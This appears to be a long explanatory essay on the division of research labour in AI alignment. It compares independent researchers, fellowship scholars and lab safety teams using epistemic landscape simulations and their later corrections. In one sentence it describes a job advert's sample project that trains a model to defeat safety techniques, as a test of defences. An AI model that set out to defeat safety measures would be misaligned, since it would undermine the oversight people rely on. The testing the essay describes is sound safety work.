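# Independent alignment researchers and lab safety teams as mavericks and followers

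## What are mavericks and followers, and who does alignment research?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human goals, values and intentions. Nobody yet has a general way to guarantee this for an advanced system in unfamiliar situations. Testing can reveal failures, but Singh (2026) points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that it cannot prove that no serious ones remain. Because the main problem is unsolved and there are many competing approaches to it, it matters a good deal how researchers divide themselves among those approaches.

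*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) uses a computer simulation to study how scientists divide up research, which philosophers of science call the division of cognitive labour. In the simulation, scientists search a landscape for good ideas. Mavericks avoid what others have tried, while followers build on it. Alignment research is often described in similar terms, with people outside the AI companies trying new ideas and safety teams inside them refining known ones. Whether the terms fit these two groups depends on the model's definitions, which are narrower than the everyday meanings.

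### The landscape

Weisberg and Muldoon's epistemic landscape represents one research topic, roughly what a specialised conference or an advanced monograph would cover. One of their examples is young children's pretend play.

Each point on the landscape is an approach to the topic. An approach consists of the questions a researcher asks, the instruments and techniques for gathering data, the methods for analysing it, and the background theories for interpreting it. Changing any of these moves the researcher to a different point. A point's height is its significance, meaning how much the truth that the approach would uncover matters to science. The model assumes that everyone working on the topic would judge significance in nearly the same way.

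A realistic landscape would need many dimensions. Weisberg and Muldoon used two for the approach and one for height, on a square grid of 101 by 101 patches, which makes 10,201 approaches. Opposite edges join up, so an agent never reaches a border. The ground is flat and worth nothing except where two hills rise from it, each with a Gaussian shape:

f(x, y) = A · exp(−[a(x − x₀)² + b(x − x₀)(y − y₀) + c(y − y₀)²])

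Here (x₀, y₀) is the summit, A sets its height, and a, b and c control how the hill spreads. A is 0.75 for one hill and 0.70 for the other, so one summit is slightly better. The two hills represent the assumption that good approaches cluster together and that a topic usually has more than one cluster.

The simulated scientists start at random places on the flat ground without a map, and they learn the height of a patch by visiting it. Each visit leaves a mark, which stands for a publication. Followers and mavericks can read the marks on the eight patches around their own. Distance on the grid represents how similar the scientists' work is, not geographic distance.

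Research in this model is also very easy, because visiting a patch uses no resources, always succeeds and never exhausts the patch. Weisberg and Muldoon themselves warned against drawing quantitative conclusions before anyone had relaxed these assumptions.

Alignment as a whole is probably too wide to be one landscape. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* sorts the field into dozens of agendas, from adjusting a model's outputs after training to mathematical theories of agency. Many of these look closer than the whole field to what Weisberg and Muldoon call a "topic". Someone who leaves a crowded agenda to start a new one may therefore be leaving the landscape altogether, which agents in Weisberg and Muldoon's model cannot do, so the term "maverick" may not fit that person.

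### Three ways of moving

A control agent ignores the other agents. It faces in some direction and steps one patch forward. If the new patch is more significant than the last, it steps forward again. If the new patch is less significant, it goes back and turns to face a random direction. If the two are equally significant, it usually stays put but has a 2% chance of moving in a random direction.

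A follower checks which of the eight surrounding patches are already marked. If any marked patch is better than its own, it moves to the best of them. If none is better, it moves to an unmarked neighbour, or stops if all eight are marked. If all eight are unmarked, it picks one at random.

A maverick first compares its patch with the one it came from. If the new patch is worse, it steps back and takes a new random direction. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring patch that nobody has visited, choosing at random if there are several. If every neighbouring patch has been visited, it moves to a better one, or stops if there is none.

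Suppose an agent has just climbed from a patch worth 55 to one worth 60. Colleagues have already worked on two neighbouring patches, worth 62 and 65. The other five neighbours are untouched. One of them is worth 70 and another 58, though no agent can know this in advance.

If a control agent in this position faces the patch worth 58, it steps there, finds it worse, steps back and turns at random. If it then faces the patch worth 65, it steps there, finds it better and continues one patch further. It does not detect that another agent had already visited the patch worth 65.

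A follower first moves to the marked patch worth 65. If no marked patch around it is better, the follower then moves to an unmarked patch, which might be worth 61. The patch worth 65 is now adjacent and higher, so the follower returns to it on its third move.

A maverick skips the 62 and the 65, although both are known improvements, and picks one of the five untouched patches. Suppose it lands on the 58. That is worse than 60, so it steps back to 60 on its second move. On its third move it picks another untouched patch and finds the 70. With worse luck it would have needed several more turns.

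Weisberg and Muldoon state in a footnote that their model tracks only exploration, which means trying approaches whose value is unknown. It leaves out exploitation, which means getting more out of approaches already known to yield results. Exploitation would require a cost of doing research and some gap between finding a good approach and producing results with it, and the model has neither. Followers therefore explore, as mavericks do, using other agents' marks as a guide. No agent in the model does exploitative work, such as spending two years making a known technique reliable.

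Hill-climbing means making small changes and keeping those that improve a known measure, which is different from being a follower or a maverick. The control agent is the clearest hill-climber of the three (Weisberg and Muldoon call its rule "hill climbing with experimentation"), but followers and mavericks also climb. They differ in how they use the marks as they climb. In the 2009 simulations, groups made up only of mavericks did far better than groups of either other kind, but later work has corrected this result.

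### What makes a maverick

The maverick rule depends only on the agent's own last step and what others have already tried, not on temperament, unpopular opinions or employment. A researcher whose views most colleagues reject is better described as a follower if they spend their career working through an agenda that somebody else opened. An employee of a large company who reads the literature to find gaps and then works on them is behaving like a maverick.

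The roles are also strategies that one person can combine. Weisberg and Muldoon treat a population of mavericks and followers as equivalent to one in which every scientist plays each part some of the time. A researcher may follow others' work closely for most of the year and try something untested for the rest.

The word "independent" has two meanings here. When Weisberg and Muldoon write of scientists acting independently, they mean the control agents, who behave as though nobody else were doing research. An independent alignment researcher is one who works without an employer. Such a person could be a maverick, but only by keeping track of what others have done. Someone who works alone and reads little is closer to a control agent, and will sometimes repeat finished work without knowing it.

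Parts of the field have drawn roughly this kind of complaint. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that academics in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining its insides. The academics think the newcomers engage too little with mainstream venues and so tend to rediscover existing methods. Their complaint doesn't measure how often this happens, and it concerns trainees more than independent researchers. But it does show how newcomers can look like explorers to each other and like control agents to academics in a neighboring field.

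### Three groups of alignment researchers

Independent researchers choose their own topics and live on personal grants or savings, which also pay for their computing. They work with models that companies have released, because the developers of the leading models keep the inner workings private.

Independent researchers have no employer, but they still depend on funders, and there are few of those. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer, which is itself mainly funded by the foundation. Non-profits, universities and individual researchers all receive some of that money. An independent researcher who expects to apply there again has a reason to think about what its grantmakers find promising.

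A fellowship scholar has a place on a fixed-term research programme, usually with a mentor. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that take applicants from outside the usual hiring routes, have a defined cohort, curriculum or mentorship, and pay a stipend, cover costs or charge nothing. Most run once or twice a year. The Anthropic Residency, a paid placement for established technical leaders, lasts six weeks to six months.

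Mentors and participants usually choose the topic together, and the mentor often has the first say. Several programmes publish lists of projects or mentors for applicants to choose from. In December 2026, Garg sorted the lists of four programmes by research theme in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Access to computing and models depends on the host, and a placement inside an AI company can in principle offer resources that a remote project cannot.

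A lab safety team works inside a company that trains frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The company pays a salary with no fixed end date and sets at least the broad problem. In October 2026, the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo reviewed some of the job adverts in *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*. Anthropic was offering $350,000 to $500,000 a year for alignment researchers and engineers to work on supervising models that exceed human ability in some field. The advert included a sample project in which researchers train a model to defeat safety techniques, then see how well the existing defences hold up. Researchers have plenty of room for judgement in work like this, within the problem the company has set.

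Lab staff probably have the best access to models and computing on the whole, but Transformer found that access varies within companies and that some employees report having little more than academics do. Unlike independent and university scientists, lab researchers also need their company's clearance before they publish.

Many alignment researchers fit none of these descriptions. University groups offer a lot of intellectual freedom but little computing power. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research use donations to employ staff, and aim for something like academic freedom at a faster pace. Governments also run institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Well-known researchers have left the big firms to found new companies, called "neolabs". Singh calls these independent research laboratories, but in a different sense of "independent", since 29 of them have raised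 a combined $23 billion.

Researchers also move between groups. Jacob Hilton studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center. A researcher's group is where they work at a given time, but their research habits may come from somewhere else.

### How many people there are

No census of the field exists. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) arrived at about 300 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one) in technical AI safety, a slightly wider field than alignment. McAleese came close to counting independents by going through about six months of authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and putting about 80 people in a category called "Other". McAleese revised the estimate after a reader objected that most of the Forum's authors had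 employers and that the estimate counted them twice.

McAleese repeated the exercise in September 2025 and estimated that there were about 600 technical full-time equivalents at some 70 organisations, plus about 500 people in policy, governance and other non-technical work. He found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and made what he called an intuitive guess for each one, so the total is rough. The list also included Apart Research twice by mistake. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that the list counted 10 people in his group, where he would have said 18, and that it missed many academics who do safety research without calling it that.

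The list also fits the three groups badly. Its entries for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta add up to 90 people. The count goes by organisation, so hardly any entry is a lone researcher. Fellowship scholars are mostly missing too. By one estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year. If each worked full-time for three months, an assumption made only for scale, they would add up to 500 to 625 full-time equivalents, about as many as McAleese's technical total. Most of the people McAleese counted work at non-profits, universities, government institutes and small companies, and they have no place in the picture of outsiders exploring while labs refine.

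Newer figures cover only the companies and are much higher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote in March that the companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary of that column, puts them at roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had listed 15 technical people six months earlier. Hiring alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Mentat notes that the column did not define safety work, so its count may well include many people McAleese would have left out.

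The number of alignment researchers depends heavily on what counts as alignment research. Arb Research's review estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs and is the daily work of the teams that finish a model after its main training run. Counting them gives the labs the largest group in the field, compared with about a seventh of the field without them, on McAleese's figures. The choice also affects how we judge the labs' work, since iterative alignment, as described, is close to hill-climbing.

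### The common picture as a hypothesis

The common picture makes two testable claims, that independents and fellowship scholars mostly try approaches nobody has tried, and that lab safety teams mostly refine approaches that have already worked. Testing either claim requires a record of what people chose to work on, what others had already published at the time, and whether the choice moved toward that work or away from it, none of which can be inferred from an employer's name on a paper.

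There are reasons to doubt the picture even without looking at any such record. A scholar who takes a project from a mentor's list may be following the mentor. A lab team with an unreleased model can try things that nobody outside the company can. Weisberg and Muldoon also assumed that mavericks cost more than followers, because followers can borrow techniques and equipment from their neighbours. But independents often have the least money to spend.

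Transformer offers a rival account, in which alignment researchers form a small community, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, who share funders, offices and friends, and whose research gathers in a few clusters when it could cover a wider range of approaches. If that is right, followers may be common in all three groups, and it would be hard to predict whether a researcher explores from who pays them.

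## What do the landscape models show once their errors are corrected?

In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, mavericks appeared to be far better at research than followers or control agents. Six years later, three other philosophers read the program and found that two of the three kinds of agent did not follow the published rules for movement. The corrected results are much less favorable to mavericks. In later models, a mixture of strategies can help, but only under particular conditions, which differ from model to model.

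### The 2009 results

Weisberg and Muldoon measured success by how many cycles passed before agents had reached both summits, where a cycle gives every agent one turn. They also measured coverage, which they call "epistemic progress" and define as the percentage of patches on the two hills that at least one agent had visited.

Groups of 10 mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking an average of 80 cycles. Groups of 10 control agents found both in 95% of runs but took an average of 6,075 cycles. No group of 10 followers found both peaks within 1,000 cycles, and only 3% found even one. A group of 400 mavericks had visited 90% of the hills after 200 cycles, while a group of 400 followers had visited only 17% after 1,000.

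Weisberg and Muldoon then added 10 mavericks to 100 followers, and coverage after 500 cycles rose from 0.07 to 0.15. They call this "a 214% increase", but 0.15 is 214% of 0.07, so the increase is 114%. They made the same mistake with 400 followers, where coverage rose from 0.17 to 0.28, an increase of 65% rather than 165%.

Weisberg and Muldoon also argued that the mavericks had made the followers more productive by helping them to "get unstuck" and reach better ground. The gain was 0.08 with 100 followers and 0.11 with 400. If the mavericks had done all the extra work themselves, it should have been about the same in both groups, or slightly smaller in the larger one.

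Their figures for mavericks working alone make this less convincing. Ten mavericks without any followers covered 0.12 of the hills in 500 cycles, more than either gain. The mavericks' own visits could therefore account for all the improvement in both groups. The only remaining sign of stimulation is the small difference between 0.08 and 0.11.

### Two errors in the program

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, compared the control agents with two cruder kinds of searcher. The first kind walks in a straight line without turning or trying to climb. Because opposite edges of the grid join up, a line at almost any angle eventually crosses the whole landscape. Ten of these walkers found both peaks in 4,988 of 5,000 runs, in 1,855 steps on average. The second kind moves at random across flat ground and heads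 uphill after reaching a slope. Ten of these found both peaks in 4,944 of 5,000 runs, in 249 steps on average.

Both did much better than the 6,075 cycles Weisberg and Muldoon reported for control agents. The random walkers had an advantage on the hills because they could sense which way was up, while control agents had to find out by trial and error. Alexander and colleagues doubted this could explain a 24-fold difference, so they looked at the original code.

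Under the published rule, control agents begin every turn with a step forward, so on flat ground they should walk in a straight line and occasionally change direction. The program left out the step forward, so a control agent on flat ground stood still on 98% of its turns and stepped in a random direction on the other 2%. This made control agents extremely slow, because most of the landscape is flat and every agent starts on flat ground.

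A follower should move to a marked neighbouring patch only if that patch is better than its own, but a one-symbol error in the program also let it move to an equal one. Suppose a follower starts on flat ground with nobody else nearby. None of its neighbouring patches is marked, so it moves to one at random. The only marked patch around it is now the one it just left. Both patches are worth zero, so the follower steps back. It has now marked both patches, and it moves back and forth between them until the run ends.

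Followers could get onto a hill only if they happened to start near one. This explains why, in the 2009 results, groups of 200 followers found both peaks in only 12% of runs but took just 56 cycles on average when they did. The followers that mavericks supposedly got "unstuck" were mostly stuck because of the error.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018), in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, rewrote the model in another programming language, FreePascal, and replicated the 2009 results. The replication rules out a fault in the original software, but it doesn't vindicate the results, because a faithful copy of the code reproduces its errors too. They noticed that the code for followers used "greater or equal" where the 2009 article had "greater". They also tried two alternative follower rules and found that small changes in how agents behave can alter the results considerably.

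### The corrected results

With both errors fixed, mavericks lose most of their lead. The table compares the original success rates with Alexander and colleagues' corrected figures.

| | Mavericks | Followers | Control agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents find both peaks, 2009 | 99% of runs | 0% | 95% |
| 10 agents find both peaks, corrected | 75% | 79% | 100% |
| Median steps to both peaks, 100 agents, corrected | 54 | 52 | 41 |
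| Coverage after 500 steps, 100 agents, corrected | 37% | 23% | 74% |

With the errors corrected, followers find the peaks about as quickly as mavericks. Control agents are faster than either, probably because they cross the flat ground in straight lines while mavericks and followers wander. The mavericks' success rate also fell from 99% to 75%, although neither error was in their rule. Alexander and colleagues ended a run after 500 steps without progress, which may account for some of that drop.

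Mavericks still cover more of the hills than followers, so that part of the original finding holds. But control agents, which ignore everyone else's work, cover twice as much as mavericks. So on this landscape there is no sign that avoiding what others have tried is better than ignoring it.

Alexander and colleagues also simulated "swarm" scientists, who steer by the positions and directions of their neighbours and sometimes guess the way to the nearest summit. Mavericks, followers and control agents stop when they find a peak, but swarm scientists keep moving and visiting new patches. Alexander and colleagues therefore warn that comparing the swarms' coverage with that of the other groups is probably not meaningful. The warning doesn't apply to comparisons among the other three groups, or to the time any group takes to reach the peaks.

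Swarms found the peaks quickly. In a group of 100 scientists who each kept a distance from the others, the median time to reach both peaks was 37 steps. Alexander and colleagues take this as evidence that a group in which everyone uses the same strategy can search very efficiently. The comparison somewhat favors the swarm, though, because only its scientists get flashes of insight about where the summit is.

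Alexander and colleagues also tested directly whether mavericks stimulate followers. They corrected the follower rule, added between 10 and 50 mavericks to groups of 100 to 400 followers, and recorded each kind's coverage separately. On their own, 100 followers covered 23% of the hills in 1,000 steps. With 50 mavericks added, the followers covered 21%. Total coverage rose, but only because the mavericks covered hills themselves. If anything, the followers hindered the mavericks. Fifty mavericks covered 19% of the hills alongside 100 followers, but only 12% alongside 400.

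This removes the main evidence in Weisberg and Muldoon's model that a mixture of strategies is valuable, but it does not show that everyone should work on the same thing. Alexander and colleagues distinguish between people working on different projects and people having different ways of choosing their projects. A research field could in principle cover many agendas without any mavericks. In earlier models by the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens, all scientists choose in essentially the same way, by weighing how promising a project is against how many others are already working on it, and they still spread out over several projects.

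### When approaches depend on each other

Weisberg and Muldoon's two hills are smooth, so a patch next to a good patch is usually good too. But in research, the value of one change can depend on another. A new instrument may be useless without the right method for analysing its data, and changing either one alone may make things worse. Alexander and colleagues studied this kind of dependence with NK landscapes, which they borrowed from evolutionary biology.

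In their version, N is the number of scientific propositions that a researcher can accept or reject. A researcher's position is a string of N ones and zeros, b₁ to b_N. K is the number of neighbouring propositions that affect how much each one contributes. The value of the whole position adds up the contributions:

f(b) = Σ fᵢ(bᵢ₋K/2, …, bᵢ, …, bᵢ₊K/2)

When K is 0, a proposition's contribution depends only on whether the researcher accepts it. When K is 2, it also depends on whether the researcher accepts the propositions on either side. The larger K is, the more contributions a single change of belief can affect.

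A researcher working alone picks one proposition at random, switches it, and keeps the change if the total value rises. With social learning, every researcher also copies any change that has improved a colleague's position. Alexander and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each combination of N and K.

When contributions were first assigned at random, so that the value of a position gave no information about the value of its neighbours, learning from others made almost no difference to how well researchers ended up. With 96 propositions and a K of 8, for example, the average final value was 0.68 without social learning and 0.70 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is because whether a change helps a researcher depends on what else that researcher believes, so a colleague with different beliefs may not benefit from copying it and may even end up worse off.

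The next model made neighbouring positions similar in value by letting each proposition contribute more when the propositions around it had the same setting. Copying made progress much faster in this model. With the same N and K as before, the mean number of steps fell from about 995 to 253, and final values rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.93.

Weisberg and Muldoon's hills are strongly correlated in this sense, so their landscape favoured learning from others from the start. It is hard to know whether a real field resembles it, because nobody can see the shape of a field's landscape in advance. Alexander and colleagues add, though they didn't simulate it, that errors could hurt mavericks in particular. If somebody visits an excellent patch and mistakenly publishes a low value for it, mavericks will avoid the patch and could miss the peak for a very long time.

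The NK simulations test whether copying helps, not whether a mixture of mavericks and followers does, because every agent in the social version copies. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, objects to Alexander and colleagues' interpretation of the landscape. An NK landscape usually represents possible solutions to a single problem, so the best outcome is for everyone to reach the highest point. An epistemic landscape represents different approaches that complement one another, so a community that crowds onto the highest peak has divided its labour badly, even though it has found the most productive approach.

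### Scientists who can see further

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, built a landscape model in which a mixture does help, with one restriction. Thoma started from a puzzle in Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), who recommended a mixed community even though an all-maverick group beat every mixture in their simulations. They defended the mixture by assuming that mavericks cost more, but never put that cost into their model.

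Thoma blamed two features of the model. The first is that followers spend much of their time repeating other people's work, although only the first visit to a patch counts towards success. Real researchers who build on others' work seldom repeat it. Thoma's example is the economist John Hicks, who followed Keynes's lead after reading the *General Theory* but did not duplicate Keynes's work.

The second is that agents can see and move only one patch at a time. Thoma suggests thinking of a round as about two months of research. A scientist in the 2009 model would then be unaware of any work four months away from their own, even though a real scientist could read about it in a journal.

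Thoma replaced mavericks and followers with explorers and extractors, neither of whom deliberately repeats existing work. An explorer with no one else's work in sight climbs like a control agent. If others have visited patches in view, the explorer picks the unvisited patch furthest from all of those. An extractor looks for the best patch others have found and moves to the unvisited patch closest to it. Both can see and move within a set radius, which represents how well informed and how flexible scientists are. Success is the share of the landscape's total significance that the group has discovered.

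With a radius of one patch, explorers did best without extractors. After 50 rounds, a group of 40 explorers had found 15% of the significance, compared with 8% for a group of half explorers and half extractors. The mixed group edged ahead after 300 rounds, but by then 90% of the significance had been found. Extractors had trouble because they could notice a successful explorer only if it passed right beside them.

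At a radius of three or more, mixed groups did best, extractors alone came second and explorers alone came last. The advantage of mixing grew with the radius up to 10, the largest limited radius that Thoma tested. At that radius, adding explorers also made results more predictable. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation across runs was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 for groups with 40% explorers.

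When agents could move anywhere on the landscape, mixed groups still did best, but progress was slower than at a radius of 10. Thoma attributes this to extractors rushing to the higher hill as soon as somebody found it and neglecting the lower one. The main results stayed the same on landscapes with three or four hills.

The model also shows that scientists' own discoveries can be a poor measure of their value to the group. At a radius of 10, extractors discovered more than four times as much significance per round as explorers did, even though the group needed both. Thoma suggests that prestige and research funding may help to make the explorer's role attractive.

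### Harder problems and the risk of herding

Pöyhönen first changed the 2009 model slightly by making agents wait ten steps whenever they entered an unexplored patch, which slowed exploration. He measured success as the average significance of the patches where agents stood. With this delay, groups with equal numbers of mavericks and followers reached high ground faster than mavericks alone, and correctly programmed control agents did slightly better in the mixture than mavericks did. An all-maverick group's advantage therefore depends partly on the assumption that trying something new takes no longer than continuing with something old.

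Pöyhönen then built a new model in which a patch can run out. At each step, an agent on a patch collects a fraction λ of the patch's remaining significance, and the patch loses the same amount. When λ is 0.01, one agent needs roughly 500 steps to nearly exhaust a patch. Staying on a good approach is now productive for a while, so the model contains some of the exploitation that Weisberg and Muldoon left out.

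Every agent can also see how well all the others are doing, as though through publications and conferences. The agents differ in how large a gain they require before they follow somebody. Agent i follows another agent only if

αᵢ < Δs / Δt

where Δs is how much more significant the other agent's patch is, Δt is the time needed to get there, and αᵢ (alpha) is agent i's threshold. Suppose a colleague's patch is worth 600 more and lies 20 steps away. That is a gain of 30 per step. An agent with a threshold of 1 sets off to join the colleague, while an agent with a threshold of 100 carries on climbing alone. Pöyhönen calls the first a social learner and the second an individual learner.

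On a smooth landscape, the type of agent made little difference. With λ at 0.01, 50 individual learners had collected 40.5% of the available significance after 400 steps, compared with 40.1% for 50 social learners and 41.1% for a group with a wide spread of thresholds.

Pöyhönen then scattered over the landscape small bumps, which represent poor approaches that no small change can improve. With 200 bumps, individual learners collected 7.4%, because they climbed the nearest bump and stayed there. Social learners collected 14.6%, because a distant colleague's success gave them a reason to walk downhill to reach something better.

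The social learners' weakness was herding. When one of them found a hill, the rest followed, and once they had used it up, none of them knew where the other hill was. On rugged ground they often failed to find it within 1,000 steps. Replacing 10 of the 50 social learners with individual learners improved the results, especially after the first 500 steps, because at least one individual learner was usually still working on the neglected hill and could lead the others there. Groups did best with 10% to 20% individual learners. Above that share, too many agents got stuck on bumps.

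Pöyhönen sometimes calls these individual learners mavericks, but unlike the mavericks in the 2009 model, they don't avoid patches that others have visited. Their value comes from staying where they are when everyone else leaves, which makes them closer to control agents. In this model, a community gains from having a few people who aren't easily distracted by other people's success, whether or not their ideas are new.

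The benefit also depends on how difficult the problem is and how quickly patches are depleted. On extremely rugged landscapes, even mixed groups made little progress, and success depended largely on luck. With 200 bumps and λ raised to 0.1, so that a single agent could use up a patch quickly, individual learners did better than social learners (41.1% versus 34.0%), and the group with varied thresholds did best (44.5%).

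On smooth landscapes, Thoma found a clear benefit from mixing and Pöyhönen found almost none. Several differences between their agents could explain this. Thoma's agents can jump straight to a distant patch, while Pöyhönen's have to get there step by step. Thoma's extractors also spread out around a discovery because they look for unvisited patches, while Pöyhönen's social learners head for the same spot. Neither author tested which difference is responsible.

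### How far the results can be trusted

None of these models uses data from real research communities. Pöyhönen describes such simulations as thought experiments run on a computer, which show what would follow if a landscape had a certain shape and scientists behaved in a certain way. Alexander and colleagues doubt that this method can ever establish the benefits of mixed strategies, because so much depends on the shape of the landscape, which nobody knows. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* argues that we can learn nothing reliable about actual scientific inquiry from recent simulations of this kind until their results have passed robustness tests. The 2009 model supports that caution, since its most striking results depended on one missing step and one wrong symbol.

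Landscape models are only one way to study the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) calls the literature "vast and growing" and also describes models that vary who communicates with whom. One concern, similar to Pöyhönen's herding, is that researchers may settle on a misleading idea and stop looking for a better one if it spreads too quickly. But if information spreads too slowly, most of the community may not learn of an important discovery for a long time.

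A few results remain after the corrections, each under its own conditions:

- Mavericks cover more ground than followers on a smooth landscape where trying something new costs nothing. Control agents cover more than either.
- Adding mavericks to followers on that landscape raises total coverage through the mavericks' own work, without making the followers more productive.
- Copying other people's improvements speeds up progress when similar approaches have similar value. It makes little difference when they don't.
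- A mixture of explorers and extractors does best when scientists know about work fairly unlike their own, can switch to it, and avoid repeating it.
- A minority of individual learners helps a community of social learners when the problem has many dead ends but is still manageable, and when good approaches take a long time to exhaust.

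## How can exploration be measured, and who explores in other sciences?

In a landscape model, the programmer writes each agent's rule and the simulation computes where the agent goes. Anyone who studies real researchers has to start with where they went and infer what rule they may have followed.

Publication records show who worked on what, but they are only indirect evidence of how people chose their projects, which Alexander and colleagues treat as a separate matter. Suppose two people each publish the first paper on a topic. One searched the literature for a topic nobody had worked on, as a maverick would, and the other took a suggestion from a senior colleague. Their records look the same. A long series of choices is better evidence, since somebody who picks unstudied topics eight times out of ten is probably looking for them, but few people in a young field have made that many choices.

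### Three measures and an invented example

The simplest measure is crowding, the share of a field's existing projects that are on a topic when someone joins it. If a field has ten projects, with six on topic A, three on B and one on C, an independent researcher who joins A enters at a crowding of 0.6. A lab safety team that opens topic D at the same time, where nobody has worked, enters at 0. On this measure the independent looks like a follower and the lab team like a maverick, though people commonly picture them the other way round.

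Someone who picked one of the three existing topics at random would average a crowding of 0.33. Someone who picked one of the ten projects at random and copied its topic would average 0.46, because most of the projects are on A. The independent's choice, at 0.6, is more crowded than either average, though a single choice is weak evidence of the rule a person follows. The lab team's 0 is also ambiguous. The team may have looked for an empty topic, or it may have needed an answer for its own model and never checked whether anyone else had worked on the question, which is how a control agent behaves.

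The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between topics. Splitting A into three topics with two projects each lowers the independent's crowding to 0.2, while merging A and B into one topic raises it to 0.9.

Unpublished company work can distort the measure too. If another company has already run four unpublished projects on D, the lab team's true crowding is 4 out of 14, or 0.29. If the team heard about those projects from a new colleague who used to work at that company, it was following, but no public record would show it.

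People who change employers can be misclassified. An independent researcher who starts a project, takes a job at a company and publishes from there will appear in the record as lab staff. To link exploration to job type, an analyst needs to know where people worked when they chose the topic, which may be a year or more before the paper came out. This delay can also make projects appear in the wrong order, so that if two teams start on a topic no one has studied in the same month and one publishes a year after the other, the slower team will look like a follower.

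A second measure is a project's distance from earlier work. Analysts have estimated it from a paper's keywords, the substances it studies and the journals it cites. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) uses the journals, and treats a paper as unconventional if it cites journals that are rarely cited together. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores high on this measure because it drew on both geophysics and chemical physics. But David Baltimore's paper counts as conventional because it cited ordinary biology journals, even though it proposed the radical idea that genetic information could pass between DNA and RNA in both directions.

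Distance measures can also overlook new methods. Koppman and Leahey (2019), in *Who moves to the methodological edge*, point out that most studies of unconventional research look at topics and theories and neglect methods. A researcher who brings a new technique to an old question has moved to a new patch in Weisberg and Muldoon's terms, but a distance measure may not detect the move.

The third measure, the disruption index, uses later citations. It is high when later papers cite a work without citing the work it built on, as though it had replaced its predecessors:

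DI = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Among later papers, N_F cite the work but none of its references, N_B cite both the work and at least one of its references, and N_R cite at least one of its references but not the work. The index runs from −1 to 1. If these counts are 12, 8 and 20, the index is (12 − 8) / 40, or 0.1.

A disruption score takes years of citations to calculate, and it measures what happened to an idea after publication, not how the researcher chose it. It can miss a maverick whose untried approach leads nowhere and is never published. It can also give a high score to a follower who refines a method so well that later papers stop citing the original.

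Researchers have applied measures like these to other sciences, sometimes using millions of papers. Three of the best-known studies cover risky choices, team size and the terms of funding. None compares researchers with and without an employer, so they give only indirect evidence about independents and lab teams.

### Risky and conservative choices in biomedicine

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured distance using chemicals. Their paper is the preprint of a study published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015. They took about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, and linked two chemicals if the same article dealt with both.

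They called a link a "jump" if it involved a chemical that was new to the database, "new" if both chemicals were already in the database but no article had linked them, and "repeat" if an earlier article had linked them. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of links were repeats, 12.4% were new and 1.8% were jumps.

These shares hardly changed over the period, although the ratio of untried links to known ones rose from 22 to 1 in 1983 to 188 to 1 in 2008. Many of the untried links may have been physically impossible or not worth testing. Still, when Foster and colleagues fitted a simple model of how scientists choose among the available links, they found that the preference for known links rose sharply over time.

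They then asked whether riskier research receives more citations. Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. But a failed project usually produces no paper, and so no citations. If 100 projects that repeat known links produced 80 papers, 100 projects seeking a new link would need to produce 61 to receive as many citations in total, and 100 projects seeking a new chemical would need to produce 52.

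Foster and colleagues judged, without data on failed projects, that risky projects were unlikely to succeed that often. They therefore concluded that a scientist who only wanted citations would do best to repeat. They suggest that some scientists take risks anyway in the hope of exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry used the riskier strategies more often than other scientists, but the comparison leaves out everyone whose risky projects failed completely.

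For the same reason, the 85.8% figure doesn't show that most biomedical scientists are followers. It is a share of published links, not of people or attempted projects. The categories are also rough. A scientist who retests a familiar pair of chemicals with a new technique counts as repeating, while a drug company that names one more compound in a routine series counts as jumping.

The method would be hard to transfer to alignment. When a field is only a few years old, most combinations of ideas are new, so nearly everyone would seem to be exploring, regardless of the rule they followed. But researchers' choices could still be compared with the options available to them. If the number of untouched alignment questions grew while the share of people working on them stayed flat, that would suggest the kind of conservatism Foster and colleagues describe.

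### Small and large teams

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) applied the disruption index to more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The 2019 *Nature* version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covered more than 65 million.

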